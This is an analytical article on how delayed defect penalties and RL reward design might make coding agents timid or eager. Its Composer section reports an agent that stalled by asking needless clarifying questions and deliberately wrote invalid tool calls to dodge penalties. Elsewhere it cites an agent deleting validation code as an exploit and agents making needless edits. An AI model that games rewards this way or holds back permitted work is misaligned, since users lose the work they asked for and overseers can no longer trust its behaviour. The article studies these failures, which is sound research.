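A late penalty applies to every step in an attempt, including the sound ones. RUDDER tries to find the steps responsible. It trains a second model to predict the final reward from the whole sequence of steps, then gives each step a reward equal to the change it makes in the prediction. Suppose the prediction is 0.5 when the agent starts on the payment code. It rises to 0.7 after the agent writes a test with two competing processes, then falls to −4 after the agent deletes a check for duplicate orders. Writing the test gets +0.2, and deleting the check gets −4.7.

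Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so under a flat merge reward an agent would still prefer the cosmetic edit. The method does not remove the initial wait either, because the second model learns only from completed cases, but the agent needs fewer of them. On the paper's artificial tasks, RUDDER learned much faster than standard methods, and it improved scores on Atari games, most clearly where rewards came late.

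Several recent papers adapt the idea to language models. *RREDCoT* (2026) divides the reward among segments of a model's reasoning, and notes that estimating every segment's value by fresh sampling would be too slow for practical training. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) turns one final reward into separate credit for an agent's steps. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) combined the rewards for technology achievements in the game Crafter into a single reward at the end. A standard learner failed. The paper's method and a rival redistribution method had close scores at a horizon of 150, but at 1,000 the paper's method scored about twice as high.

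SWE-MILE applies the idea to code. While the agent works, a copy of the project replays the agent's edits and runs the tests, so that the developer can credit or penalize each step for the tests it repairs or breaks. When the agent builds a whole repository, the rules give it a small incentive to be cautious. Cui and colleagues cap the reward for one step at three newly passing tests and the penalty at six newly failing ones. An agent that broke six tests in one step and restored all six in the next would lose 0.6 and regain only 0.3, before some smaller adjustments. Restructuring code often breaks tests temporarily in this way.

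These methods work within a single attempt, whose result is known when it ends. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the field, says researchers have evaluated current methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns. It describes the problem as largely unsolved when the final reward is uncertain or may be delayed indefinitely, as with a merged change.

### Predicting the defect at merge time

The usual way to avoid the wait is to train a model on past changes whose outcomes are known, then use it to estimate the risk of a new change before the merge. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's Diff Risk Score, which predicts whether a change will cause a severe fault for users. The version then in production used about a dozen features, such as the number of files changed, the author's experience and past incidents in the same files. Holding back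 the riskiest 10% of changes would have caught 27.9% of the severe faults. A language model that Meta trained further on past changes caught about 1.5 times as many.

In principle, a prediction can replace the late penalty without making the agent more cautious. If the model estimates p correctly, deducting pL at the merge gives the same average reward as deducting L from the changes that later fail. The prediction also removes the delay and much of the noise.

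A developer who penalized every flagged change in full would instead deduct far too much. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two changes in a thousand cause an outage at Meta, and that the riskiest 10% include just over 40% of those. In 100,000 changes, about 200 would cause outages, and a little over 80 of those would be among the 10,000 flagged as riskiest. The average risk of a flagged change is therefore about 0.8%. With an L of 10, the correct average deduction is 0.08, so deducting the full 10 for each flagged change would be about 125 times too much.

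Even a proportional deduction depends on which signs of danger the model uses. The reasons and advice that Meta's review tool shows developers include past outages from the same files or folder and an unusually large number of changed lines. In the online shop, the faulty lock would have given the payment code a record of incidents, so the repair the team needs most could look the most dangerous. Abreu and colleagues point out that their older model could even flag a change that only added comments, if an earlier change to that file had caused a severe fault. A model that reads the code can correct this mistake, but it will then rate comment edits as especially safe.

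The size of a change is also an unreliable sign of risk. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that adding counts of changed lines made a risk predictor worse at the streaming service Prime Video, where about 5% of commits cause incidents. Measures of the code's structural complexity were more reliable, but penalizing complexity would discourage an agent from working on complicated code, even where a repair would be valuable.

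Meta already puts AI-written changes through a risk filter. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that merges some changes without human review. Its automated reviewer treats formatting, comments, removal of unused code and refactoring that leaves behaviour unchanged as safe. It treats substantial structural changes as a risk, and it sends a change to a person if it finds any sign of risk. RADAR-reviewed changes are reverted at a third of the rate of other changes. That could be because RADAR selects safer changes, and the paper does not present the difference as a causal estimate. In the published descriptions, Meta uses risk scores to control merging and review, not to train agents, so a risky change has to wait for a reviewer but the agent loses no reward. If the same classification were used as a reward, it would favour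 a comment edit over restructuring the order module, even if the restructuring was sound.

A crude prediction also removes the incentive to test. If the model assigns a 15% risk to every refactoring of the order module, an agent that tests and lowers the real risk to 6% earns no extra reward, so it can raise its reward only by choosing other work. The predictions of Meta's language models do depend partly on the written test plan, and the review tool prompts for a more comprehensive plan when the plan is too short. An agent trained on such a score might learn to test more carefully, or only to write longer test plans.

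## Can a learner become more cautious than its reward asks?

So far the agent has always chosen the action with the highest expected reward, so it has preferred the bug fix, which has an expected reward of 0.5, to a certain 0.4. An agent that took the certain 0.4 would be risk-averse in the strict sense, because it would prefer a safer option to a riskier one with the same or a higher expected reward. An agent that refuses a refactoring with an expected reward of −1 is not risk-averse by this definition, however harsh the penalty that produced the −1.

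A learner could still end up avoiding the bug fix if it gave bad surprises more weight than good ones, or if it stopped trying bug fixes after an early failure and never found out that it had been unlucky.

### When bad surprises count for more

Many reinforcement learning methods keep an estimate of the reward that an action brings and correct it after each try. The correction is proportional to the prediction error, which is the reward x minus the current estimate v:

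v ← v + α(x − v)

The learning rate α is a small number, such as 0.1. Suppose the numbers for the online shop change, so that a refactoring earns a reward of +2 with probability 0.9 and −8 with probability 0.1, an average of +1. A safe edit always earns 0.5. If the estimate for refactoring is 1 and α is 0.1, a success raises the estimate by 0.1 and a failure lowers it by 0.9. Successes are nine times as common, so the changes cancel on average and the estimate stays near 1.

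Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed a different rule in 2002, which Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, write out. It multiplies the correction by 1 − κ when the reward is at or above the estimate and by 1 + κ when the reward is below it. With κ at 0.5, a success raises the estimate from 1 by only 0.05, while a failure lowers it by 1.35. The estimate therefore drifts downwards until the two pulls balance:

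0.9 × (1 − κ) × (2 − v) = 0.1 × (1 + κ) × (v + 8)

With κ at 0.5, this happens at v = −0.5. The learner then gives refactoring the same value that an unbiased learner would if one refactoring in four failed.

| κ | Failure rate that would justify the estimate | Learned value of refactoring | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.00 | Refactoring |
| 0.2 | 14% | 0.57 | Refactoring |
| 0.3 | 17% | 0.29 | Safe edit |
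| 0.5 | 25% | −0.50 | Safe edit |

The learner switches to the safe edit at a κ of about 0.23, even though refactoring has twice the average reward. The safe edit's value stays at 0.5 for every κ because its reward is certain and produces no surprises. A negative κ makes the learner risk-seeking instead.

Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, generalise the rule by applying a utility function to the prediction error. In Mihatsch and Neuneier's version, this function is two straight lines that meet at zero. A concave curve, which bends downwards, also produces risk aversion and can give far more weight to a large penalty. With 1 − e^(−x), one of the curves the paper plots, the learned value of the refactoring would be about −5.7, close to the worst outcome of −8. Shen and colleagues found that their method described people's choices in an investment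 task significantly better than ordinary reinforcement learning did. This is evidence about human learners and doesn't show that a language model's training has the same asymmetry.

### Does training a language model weight penalties this way?

The standard objective for training language models is risk-neutral because it maximises the average reward, as *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out. If the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, a failure counts in proportion to its size, and κ is effectively zero.

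GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation, which upsets this proportion and makes heavy penalties matter less. In a group of three safe edits and one refactoring, the refactoring's advantage is +1.73 if it succeeds and −1.73 if it fails. The sizes are equal because the one score that differs also sets the standard deviation. A failure that scored −1,000 instead of −8 would still get −1.73. Over many such groups, training would favour the refactoring as long as it succeeded more than half the time, even if its average reward were very low. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves more generally that no advantage in a group of G attempts can exceed √(G − 1) in size.

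The paper also proves that an extreme score shrinks the differences in advantage among the other attempts in its group. In a group of two refactorings and two safe edits, a successful refactoring's advantage is 2 points higher than a safe edit's if both refactorings succeed. If the other refactoring fails, its heavy penalty reduces the gap to 0.38, which weakens the signal that the successful refactoring was worth more than a safe edit.

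This protection against a large penalty depends on the method. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that subtracts the group mean but skips the division, so a penalty of 60 is not scaled down. The protection also doesn't apply if the developer can merge only one attempt at each task and has to compare it with something other than a group.

Old data can also accidentally introduce asymmetry. When a kind of change has become much more common since the attempt was made, the correction that SWE-MILE uses cancels late rewards for that change but not late penalties, so the model learns only from the failures, as it would with κ = 1. This can delay a move towards riskier work but does not by itself make the model permanently averse to risk.

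### The hot stove effect

A learner can treat good and bad surprises equally and still end up too cautious. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. Learners repeat what has worked and drop what has not, so they soon find out if they have overrated an option they keep using, but have little chance to discover that one they dropped was better than it looked.

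Suppose a learner starts with refactoring, keeps a running average of its rewards, and switches to the safe edit as soon as the average drops below 0.5. One failure in n tries makes the average

2 − 10/n,

which is below 0.5 if n is six or less. The chance of at least one failure in the first six tries is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. These learners give up refactoring for good, because the average can't recover without new tries. Others drop out later. Two failures in the first 13 tries are also enough, which brings the total to about 55%. More than half the learners therefore settle for 0.5 when they could have had an average of 1.

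Making the penalty heavier and rarer hardly changes the share of learners that drop out early, but it greatly lengthens the period in which a single failure is enough to make a learner quit. If refactoring paid +2 in 99% of cases and −98 in the remaining 1%, the average would still be +1. A single failure in the first 66 tries would make the learner stop refactoring, and about 48% of learners would fail at least once in that period.

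Denrell and March show that slower or less precise learning weakens the effect. If the learner had to finish 20 refactorings before looking at its average, only about 13% would find it below 0.5. The delay before a revert could help, since an agent may merge many more changes before it learns of the first failure. But Denrell and March warn that slow learners also persist longer with options that really are poor. If refactoring lost the shop money, the team would pay for 20 refactorings before the agent changed course.

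The effect can also occur when the learner tries an option less often without giving it up completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner who tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. The true average is zero. An early average of +1 therefore shrinks to about 0.17 on average after the ten further tries, while an early average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67 after one. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the final estimate is −0.14 on average, and 59% of learners end up with a negative estimate. The bias grows in proportion to the spread of the rewards, so it is worse for risky options, but it shrinks as the number of tries increases.

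Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, prove a similar result for ε-greedy, a common algorithm that usually picks the option with the best average reward so far and occasionally picks at random. When one option always gives a reward of 0 and another gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, the algorithm ends up choosing the certain 0 almost every time, provided it explores less and less but never stops entirely. This happens even though it is not programmed to dislike risk. If the risky option is better on average, the algorithm eventually learns this from its random picks, but in the paper's simulations it could favour the safe option for a long time first. Giving a bonus to rarely tried options, or more weight to results from choices the algorithm was unlikely to make, restored risk neutrality in the cases the paper analyses.

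People do not always behave as this theory predicts. In two experiments in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems* (Biele, Erev and Ert, 2009), participants chose repeatedly between options in a changing environment. The typical participant did not become risk-averse. Participants were less likely to choose the risky option again after a loss than after a win, but they still chose it more often than they did after a safe choice. Denrell cites good experimental support for the hot stove effect from other studies, so the findings probably differ because the conditions did. Going back to an option that went badly makes sense when the environment changes. Codebases change too, and a module that was fragile in March may have good tests by June.

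Within a single session, a language model can become more likely to repeat an action that has just failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small language model agents that had just made a failed tool call and could see the error message. The failure made all six models more likely to write the same call again. On 19% of the test items, the most likely output was an exact copy of the failed call, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call's text in the transcript. This is imitation by a model that has already been trained, so it is weak evidence about what repeated penalties during training would do.

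### Many attempts and some randomness

The hot stove effect should be weaker in a language model than in the learner with a running average, for two reasons. One unlucky refactoring can appear in the same GRPO group as several successful ones. The policy also keeps some randomness, so a penalty makes refactoring less likely but does not rule it out, and a later success can make it more likely again.

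Both protections weaken as refactoring becomes rare. If the policy refactors in half its attempts, nearly every group of 16 contains several refactorings. If it refactors in 1% of attempts, about 15% of groups contain at least one, and at 0.1%, under 2% do. Randomness that fades on a fixed schedule doesn't guarantee enough exploration either. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) cites an earlier result that any schedule that only moves in one direction can be made to fail, either by exploring for too long or by settling too early.

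An option can also become rarer without ever producing a bad result. Jiang and colleagues prove that a standard update can lower the probability of the best action if another action is worse than the best but better than average. Suppose the agent refactors in 5% of attempts, makes a safe edit in 60%, and makes a careless rewrite in 35%, with average rewards of 1, 0.5 and −1. The overall average is 0, so refactoring has the highest advantage, but the agent makes so many more safe edits that they receive far more reinforcement in total. After one update with a step size of 1 in the simplest model of a policy, the average reward rises, but refactoring falls to 4.7% of attempts, while safe edits rise to 73% and careless rewrites fall to 22%.

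In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a task on which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. Training with REINFORCE, the basic method from which GRPO descends, then makes that response exponentially unlikely even as the reward rises steadily. Recovery can take exponentially many steps, because a response that almost never appears contributes almost nothing to an update. The problem occurs even when the updates contain no sampling noise. A penalty for moving away from the starting model does not prevent it, but regularly replacing that reference model with the latest version helps. The theorem proves that such tasks exist, not how common they are, though Huang and colleagues expect the problem to occur in practice too.

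This loss of exploration would suppress a rare safe action as readily as a rare risky one, so it is not risk aversion. It would produce a timid coding agent only if the valuable changes were the ones the model seldom attempted at the start. A deep restructuring of the order module might be such a change, but ordinary refactoring probably isn't, since Watanabe and colleagues found it in about a quarter of the agent pull requests they classified by hand.

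Jiang and colleagues tested a remedy that makes the model deliberately risk-seeking. Instead of the average reward, their objective is

(1/β) log E[e^(βr)],

where E means the average over attempts and r is the reward. A β close to zero gives the ordinary average, a negative β gives risk aversion, and a positive β puts more weight on the highest rewards. In a toy problem with 100 actions, they started the policy near an action worth 0.6 when the best was worth 1.0. Ordinary training got stuck at 0.6, while training with β at 4 or more reached 1.0. On mathematics problems, the method made language models more likely to find a right answer in several tries, and did as well as standard GRPO or better on a single try.

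Using the same objective unchanged with delayed defect penalties would be dangerous. Chasing the highest reward leads to right answers in mathematics because an answer is right or wrong every time, but a merged refactoring may survive by luck. With β at 1 and the shop's payoffs, the objective would favour refactoring over the safe edit whenever refactoring had more than about a 22% chance of success. At that threshold, the average reward for refactoring would be about −5.8.

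### Habits that spread between tasks

The learner with a running average kept a separate record for refactoring. A language model uses the same parameters for the payment code, the help pages and everything else, so an update from one task can change its behaviour on others.

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics. As the models settled on answers to questions they had solved, they also gave fewer different answers to questions they had not solved, compared with the same number of samples from the untrained model. A question with no correct attempts gives no learning signal, so training would not have had this effect if each question were independent. The models eventually solved fewer of the training questions than repeated sampling from the untrained model did. Bonuses for rarely seen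 answers reduced the loss of variety, though the simplest version did not consistently improve results on new questions.

The interference can be severe. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), further training on one problem raised a model's score on it from 11 out of 16 attempts correct to 16 out of 16. Its score on a family of problems it had already mastered fell from 64 out of 64 to 23. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports a milder, more general pattern, in which learning to solve some problems made correct solutions to others less likely.

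Easy tasks tend to benefit from this competition. *POPE* (2026) trained models on an easy problem together with an unrelated hard one, and found that reward on the easy problem rose early while progress on the hard one stalled. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) likewise found that training mainly improved performance on problems the model could already handle. But when the training set contained only hard problems, the model became steadily better at finding solutions to problems it had previously failed, while forgetting some easy ones. In a repository where the agent chooses its own work, cosmetic edits would be the easy tasks, and they would earn merge rewards from the start.

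A few penalized refactorings of the shop's payment code could therefore make the agent less willing to refactor the help pages, where a fault would do little harm. But sharing can also correct an unlucky start. A learner that keeps separate records and has given up on refactoring the payment code gets no further evidence about it, whereas a language model might regain the habit from successful refactorings elsewhere. *POPE* notes that the same mechanisms allow skills to transfer between related tasks and cause interference between unrelated ones. The experiments on mathematics can't show whether transfer or interference would dominate in a codebase, because they reward right answers immediately and include nothing like a change that passes every check and fails a month later.

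## Has a coding agent been seen avoiding risky edits to escape penalties?

Cursor reports that its coding agent, Composer, learned to avoid penalties by asking the user a question when it might otherwise have made a risky edit. Jackson and colleagues describe this briefly in their post on Composer. It seems to be the closest published case to the worry that penalties for defects will make coding agents timid.

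### How Composer learned to ask

Composer first learns in simulated coding environments. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this stage for one version, which learned from groups of attempts at the same problem. Jackson and colleagues consider the user much harder to simulate than the computer, so Cursor adds a second stage with real users. It collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version on a set of benchmarks and releases it if no result is significantly worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

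Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, but Cursor has not published the formula. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a Sequoia Capital podcast transcript, Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, would not describe the reward signal for the simulated stage. For the stage with real users, he said only that Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about the model's output. An edit that went badly could evidently lower the reward, whereas a question contained no edit to judge.

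At one point Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues write that, if nobody intervenes, editing rates "decrease precipitously". Cursor noticed the behaviour through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise it. The text of the post gives no figure for how far the rate fell before the reward change.

The post also says Composer recognised that it would not be punished for code it didn't write. Training can produce the same behaviour without that insight, because asking a question scores zero, which is better than making edits that lose reward on average.

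However, the second stage makes the comparison rough. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided infrastructure for the training, explains in the podcast that a simulation can run 16 or 128 attempts at one task, while a user's request yields only one. So the training never scored Composer's question and the edit it might have made on the same request.

### Why might the incentive "never reverse"?

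Jackson and colleagues blame a quirk in the reward function that means "the incentive never reverses", but they don't explain the quirk. The reconstruction here assumes that an edit scores 0.75 if the user keeps it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and that a question always scores 0. These numbers come from Cursor's autocomplete illustration and may not resemble Composer's. If p is the chance that the user keeps the edit, its expected reward is p − 0.25.

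| Request | Chance the user keeps the edit | Expected reward for editing | Reward for asking | Reward for asking if unfinished work costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a setting | 90% | 0.65 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Fix a reported bug | 40% | 0.15 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Rewrite the payment lock | 15% | −0.10 | 0 | −0.20 |

The agent scores highest by making the first two edits and asking about the third. If the answer raises the chance of success to 60%, the question was useful and the agent should make the edit. If the answer changes nothing, the agent can ask again, and the tenth question scores 0 just like the first, because the agent loses nothing for leaving the lock unrepaired. If the scoring deducts 0.2 for unfinished work, asking scores lower than attempting the edit, and asking is better only when the edit has less than a 5% chance of success.

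The model explains needless questions, but it doesn't fully explain a steep fall in editing, because the agent would still make every edit with more than a 25% chance of success. The reward for edits may have consisted mostly of penalties. If a kept edit earned 0 and a rejected one lost 0.25, any edit that the user might reject would score below a question, and the editing rate would keep falling towards zero. The habit of asking may also have spread from risky requests to ordinary ones, much as training on one mathematics problem can change a model's answers to others. The post doesn't contain enough detail to choose between these explanations.

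Some of the questions were probably justified. Jackson and colleagues want Composer to clarify ambiguous requests and avoid over-eager editing, and real requests are often vague. In CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions, the median task description has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. Yet the median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in the public benchmarks. Cursor hasn't published how many of the questions were useful and how many were needless, so outsiders have to rely on its judgement that Composer was asking too many.

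This kind of avoidance might not show up in the figures Cursor publishes. In a test on live traffic, a version of Composer trained on users' responses did 2.28% better on whether edits stayed in the codebase, and drew 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. If the first measure counts only edits the agent makes, it would also rise when the agent skipped risky ones. Some avoidance could show up in the second measure, because a user who wanted a repair and got a pointless question may well complain. Jackson and colleagues don't connect either figure with the episode.

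The case is limited as evidence about defect penalties. Cursor did not report training a second copy of Composer on a different reward for comparison. The post includes a chart of the editing rate over time, but every new version had also learned from new data, so a change in the rate can't be attributed to the reward alone. Feedback also came quickly, so a "risky" edit was one likely to displease the user within about an hour. The case therefore can't show how Composer would respond to a fault found a month later.

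### Broken tool calls

According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer also learned to avoid penalties by deliberately writing invalid tool calls on tasks it would probably fail. The model uses tool calls to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained a call in an invalid format, so these examples never brought a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls in the training data as negative examples.

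Training probably encouraged broken calls, even though it never included them, by penalizing the alternatives. Suppose the model makes a proper attempt at a hard task 90% of the time and breaks the call 10% of the time. If proper attempts mostly fail, their penalties make them less likely. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the broken call becomes more common even though no update rewards it. This pressure would largely disappear with a group of attempts at the same task, because the proper attempts would mainly be compared with one another. With a single attempt per user request, the comparison has to come from other, often easier, tasks.

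Developers often have good reasons to discard examples. *SWE-Master* (2026), a training method for coding agents, leaves out failed attempts caused by errors in the container, the isolated environment where the agent works. In *ExecCritic* (2026), which trains agents to repair code using test feedback, an attempt has no effect on that training if its final test run is technically invalid. Both rules protect the model from penalties for technical faults. They would create the same loophole as Cursor's only if the agent could cause the error, for instance by crashing the container when a repair was going badly.

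Cursor's remedy also becomes weaker as tasks get longer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* points out that one failed call among hundreds has little effect on the final reward. For that version, Cursor inserted a short hint where the error occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model to behave the same way without the hint. The post's example is an ordinary mistake, a call to a tool that doesn't exist, but the method should also work against a deliberately broken call if the developer can recognise one.

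### Holding back that lost very little

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, shows that a reward can make a model act less often without much loss. Jackson and colleagues trained it with a reward based on the same idea as their 25% threshold example, but the reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

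If both figures are relative changes and the number of opportunities stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Nearly all of the reduction would then have come from suggestions that users didn't want. Users may still have lost something, because the new model may have made easier suggestions on average, and an accepted bracket counts as much as an accepted function unless the measure accounts for size.

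A reward of 0 is about right when Tab shows nothing, because the programmer carries on typing. But it is too high when Composer asks a needless question, because the user has lost time and the task is still unfinished.

### Other trained agents

No other developer seems to have reported that training on production feedback taught a coding agent to ask needlessly, stop early or submit nothing. One reason may be that most published rewards for coding agents don't penalize failure. *SWE-Master* gives 1 for a patch that passes all the required tests and 0 for anything else, so a failed patch scores the same as an empty one. *ExecCritic* gives 0 for a missing patch but 0.1 for a usable one that fails its test, so the agent is better off trying.

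Under rewards of this kind, the known failures tend to be the opposite of timidity. In *SWE-Master*, about 20% of attempts ran out of tokens or turns before the agent submitted anything. They scored zero despite partial progress, and training eventually collapsed. The remedy was to submit whatever patch existed at the limit, for a reduced reward. Before training, the model in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* typically searched, edited, built and then asked for help. After training, it mostly ran builds and upgraded dependencies. Asking for help could not make a build pass, and the later exploit, deleting the validation code, was a bold edit.

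In a closer parallel, *RLDE* (2026) trained a model to improve ordinary prose step by step by replacing, inserting or deleting text, or by doing nothing. The trained model favoured replacements and doing nothing over insertions and deletions. The paper relates this to a reward that valued stable quality scores as well as improvement. This is consistent with a model learning to avoid changes that might disturb its scores. But the paper doesn't show that the insertions the model avoided would have been worthwhile, and the rewards came from automatic measures such as readability.

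Even a clear case of early stopping could have a cause other than a penalty for defects. The reward for Composer 2 in simulation includes a deduction that grows with the length of an attempt, measured by things like thinking, tool calls and turns. Cursor designed the deduction to make the model quick on easy tasks while letting it think longer on hard ones. If the deduction were too large, an agent could learn to finish early even without a penalty for bugs.

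In recent tests, coding agents have more often stopped too late than too early. *Termination Lag* (2026) followed five models on three benchmarks and found that, in successful attempts, roughly a third to more than half of the steps came after the first correct patch. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), when an agent's own tests first passed, the experimenters asked whether it wanted to submit. It agreed in only 6–7% of 439 cases, although in most of the others its patch already passed the hidden tests. These benchmarks set the agent a definite task, so it has little chance to choose easier work, and they don't involve agents trained on delayed penalties.

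### Showing an agent what it might break

An agent may also hold back because of what it learns during a task. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) gave agents information about risk while they worked, without changing their training. Their tool finds which tests depend on which parts of a Python project and lists them in a text file. After an edit, the agent looks up the tests at risk, runs them and tries to fix anything it broke.

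The first experiment used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model, on 100 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. The second column of results covers an agent told to write tests first but given no map of the tests at risk.

| Result on 100 tasks | Default prompt | Test-first instructions | Instructions and test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
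| Empty patches | 14 | 25 | 26 |
| Previously passing tests broken | 562 | 799 | 155 |
| Share of those tests broken | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |

Alonso and colleagues attribute the rise in empty patches to the map, writing that the agent abstained more often when the map indicated risk. The middle column makes this doubtful, because instructions without a map had already raised the number of empty patches from 14 to 25, and the set-up with the map had 26.

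Two tasks also account for 390 of the 407 fewer test failures. In one, the default agent broke all 322 tests and the agent with the map broke 12. In the other, the default agent broke all 80, while the agent with the map submitted nothing. The number of patches that broke at least one test fell only from 26 to 25. The map may have prevented some very bad patches, but the experiment provides little evidence that it made breakages less common, and the paper reports no significance tests.

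The agent with the map left 12 more patches empty than the default agent but resolved only two fewer tasks. Dropping 12 of the default agent's patches at random would have lost about four solutions, since it resolved 36% of the tasks for which it produced a patch. Alonso and colleagues suggest scoring agents by the percentage of bugs resolved minus the percentage of tests broken, with the second weighted more heavily. Even with equal weights, the agent with the map scores 27.2 and the default agent 24.9, though a team that urgently needed one of the missing fixes might still prefer the default agent.

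In a second experiment, which used a different model and agent and a revised version of the tool, the agent attempted more tasks when it had the test map. On 25 tasks, empty patches fell from 15 to 8 and resolved bugs rose from 6 to 8, and the agent broke no tests with or without the map. Alonso and colleagues think the map helped the agent find its way around the code. With the map, the agent resolved four tasks on which it had previously submitted nothing, but failed to resolve two that it had resolved without it. The researchers attribute those two losses to randomness in the model, which could also explain the net gain of two.

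## Are today's coding agents too timid or too eager?

Composer's needless questions and the empty patches in TDAD are unusual among recent findings. In most tests, current coding agents show the opposite fault. They edit code that already works, keep refactoring after it stops helping, and run checks nobody asked for. These results may count against the prediction that defect penalties will make agents timid, depending on what kind of work the agents overdo and which rewards they learned from.

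### Old reports of fixed bugs

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, FixedBench, from 200 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each task normally gives an agent a project and a report of a bug in it. The researchers applied the developers' own fix before giving the agent the report. To pass, the agent must leave the code unchanged, though it may add tests, comments or documentation. Such situations are common in practice, since duplicates can make up as much as 49% of all bug reports, according to an earlier study cited in the paper.

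The agent could read the project's history, in which the latest commit was the fix, and could run the tests in a working environment. Even so, the five models in the study made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases. The researchers also compared four sets of instructions for two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini.

| Instructions | Needless edits, Sonnet 4.6 | Needless edits, GPT-5.4 mini |
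|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or make no changes if it is gone | 19.5% | 11.5% |

Asking the agent to first reproduce the bug made no difference to Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Needless edits became much rarer only when the instructions described making no change as acceptable.

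The records of Sonnet's runs help explain why. Under both the third and fourth instructions, Sonnet acknowledged in about 80% of runs that the bug was gone, but it left the code alone in only 65.5% of runs under the third and 80.5% under the fourth. So in some runs it edited the code even though it had correctly concluded that there was nothing to fix. When Sonnet had only the bug report and made a needless edit, it usually fixed a similar problem that the report didn't mention. In nearly half of those runs, it made an edit that didn't change what the program did. These shares are approximate because a language model labelled the runs, and it missed about a quarter of the behaviours that human readers had marked.

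Longer reasoning barely helped. GPT-5.4 mini's rate of correct abstention rose by about four percentage points between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, which is within the margin of error.

Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change. They didn't train a model to test this, but the explanation fits the usual rewards, under which an empty patch scores no better than a failed one.

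### Half-finished fixes

The same study includes a reversed version of the test. For 150 tasks, the researchers replaced the developers' fix with a failed patch from a weaker model, GPT-5 nano. The bug was still there, so the right response was to edit the code.

With the report alone, Sonnet edited the code in 29.3% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 22.7% (the paper's text gives 23.7%, but its table implies the lower figure). When the instructions allowed them to make no changes, the rates fell to 18.7% and 6.4%.

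An agent that could tell working code from broken code would have edited none of the fixed projects and all of the half-fixed ones. Instead, GPT-5.4 mini edited the broken code much less often than the working code, and Sonnet edited the two at similar rates. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-5 nano had failed the 150 tasks, so they are probably harder than average. Still, whether the code worked seems to have had little influence on whether the agents edited it. The agents may have assumed the work was done when they saw a patch that looked like a fix.

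Sonnet solved 27.3% of these tasks when it started from the original bug but only 8.7% when it started from the half-finished fix, mostly because it attempted far fewer repairs. In the second condition, it edited the code only 29.3% of the time. About 30% of those edits succeeded, so it was about as good at repairing the code as before, unless it happened to pick the easier cases.

Giving Sonnet permission to abstain prevented 15.5 needless edits per 100 fully fixed projects but lost 2.7 repairs per 100 half-fixed ones. For a team that received equal numbers of both, the permission would be worthwhile unless a missed repair did more harm than about six needless edits. This estimate is rough because the loss of 2.7 repairs is within the margin of error. On ordinary bugs that nobody had tried to fix, neither model solved fewer tasks when it had permission to abstain.

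These agents were both too eager and too timid on the same benchmark. A reward that simply discouraged editing would reduce the first error but increase the second, unless the agent also got better at checking whether the code works.

### How much of a patch does the task need?

FixedBench used tasks that needed no edit. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, measured how much of an agent's patch was unneeded on tasks that required edits. They split each of 7,660 successful patches by 18 models into blocks of neighbouring lines, removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

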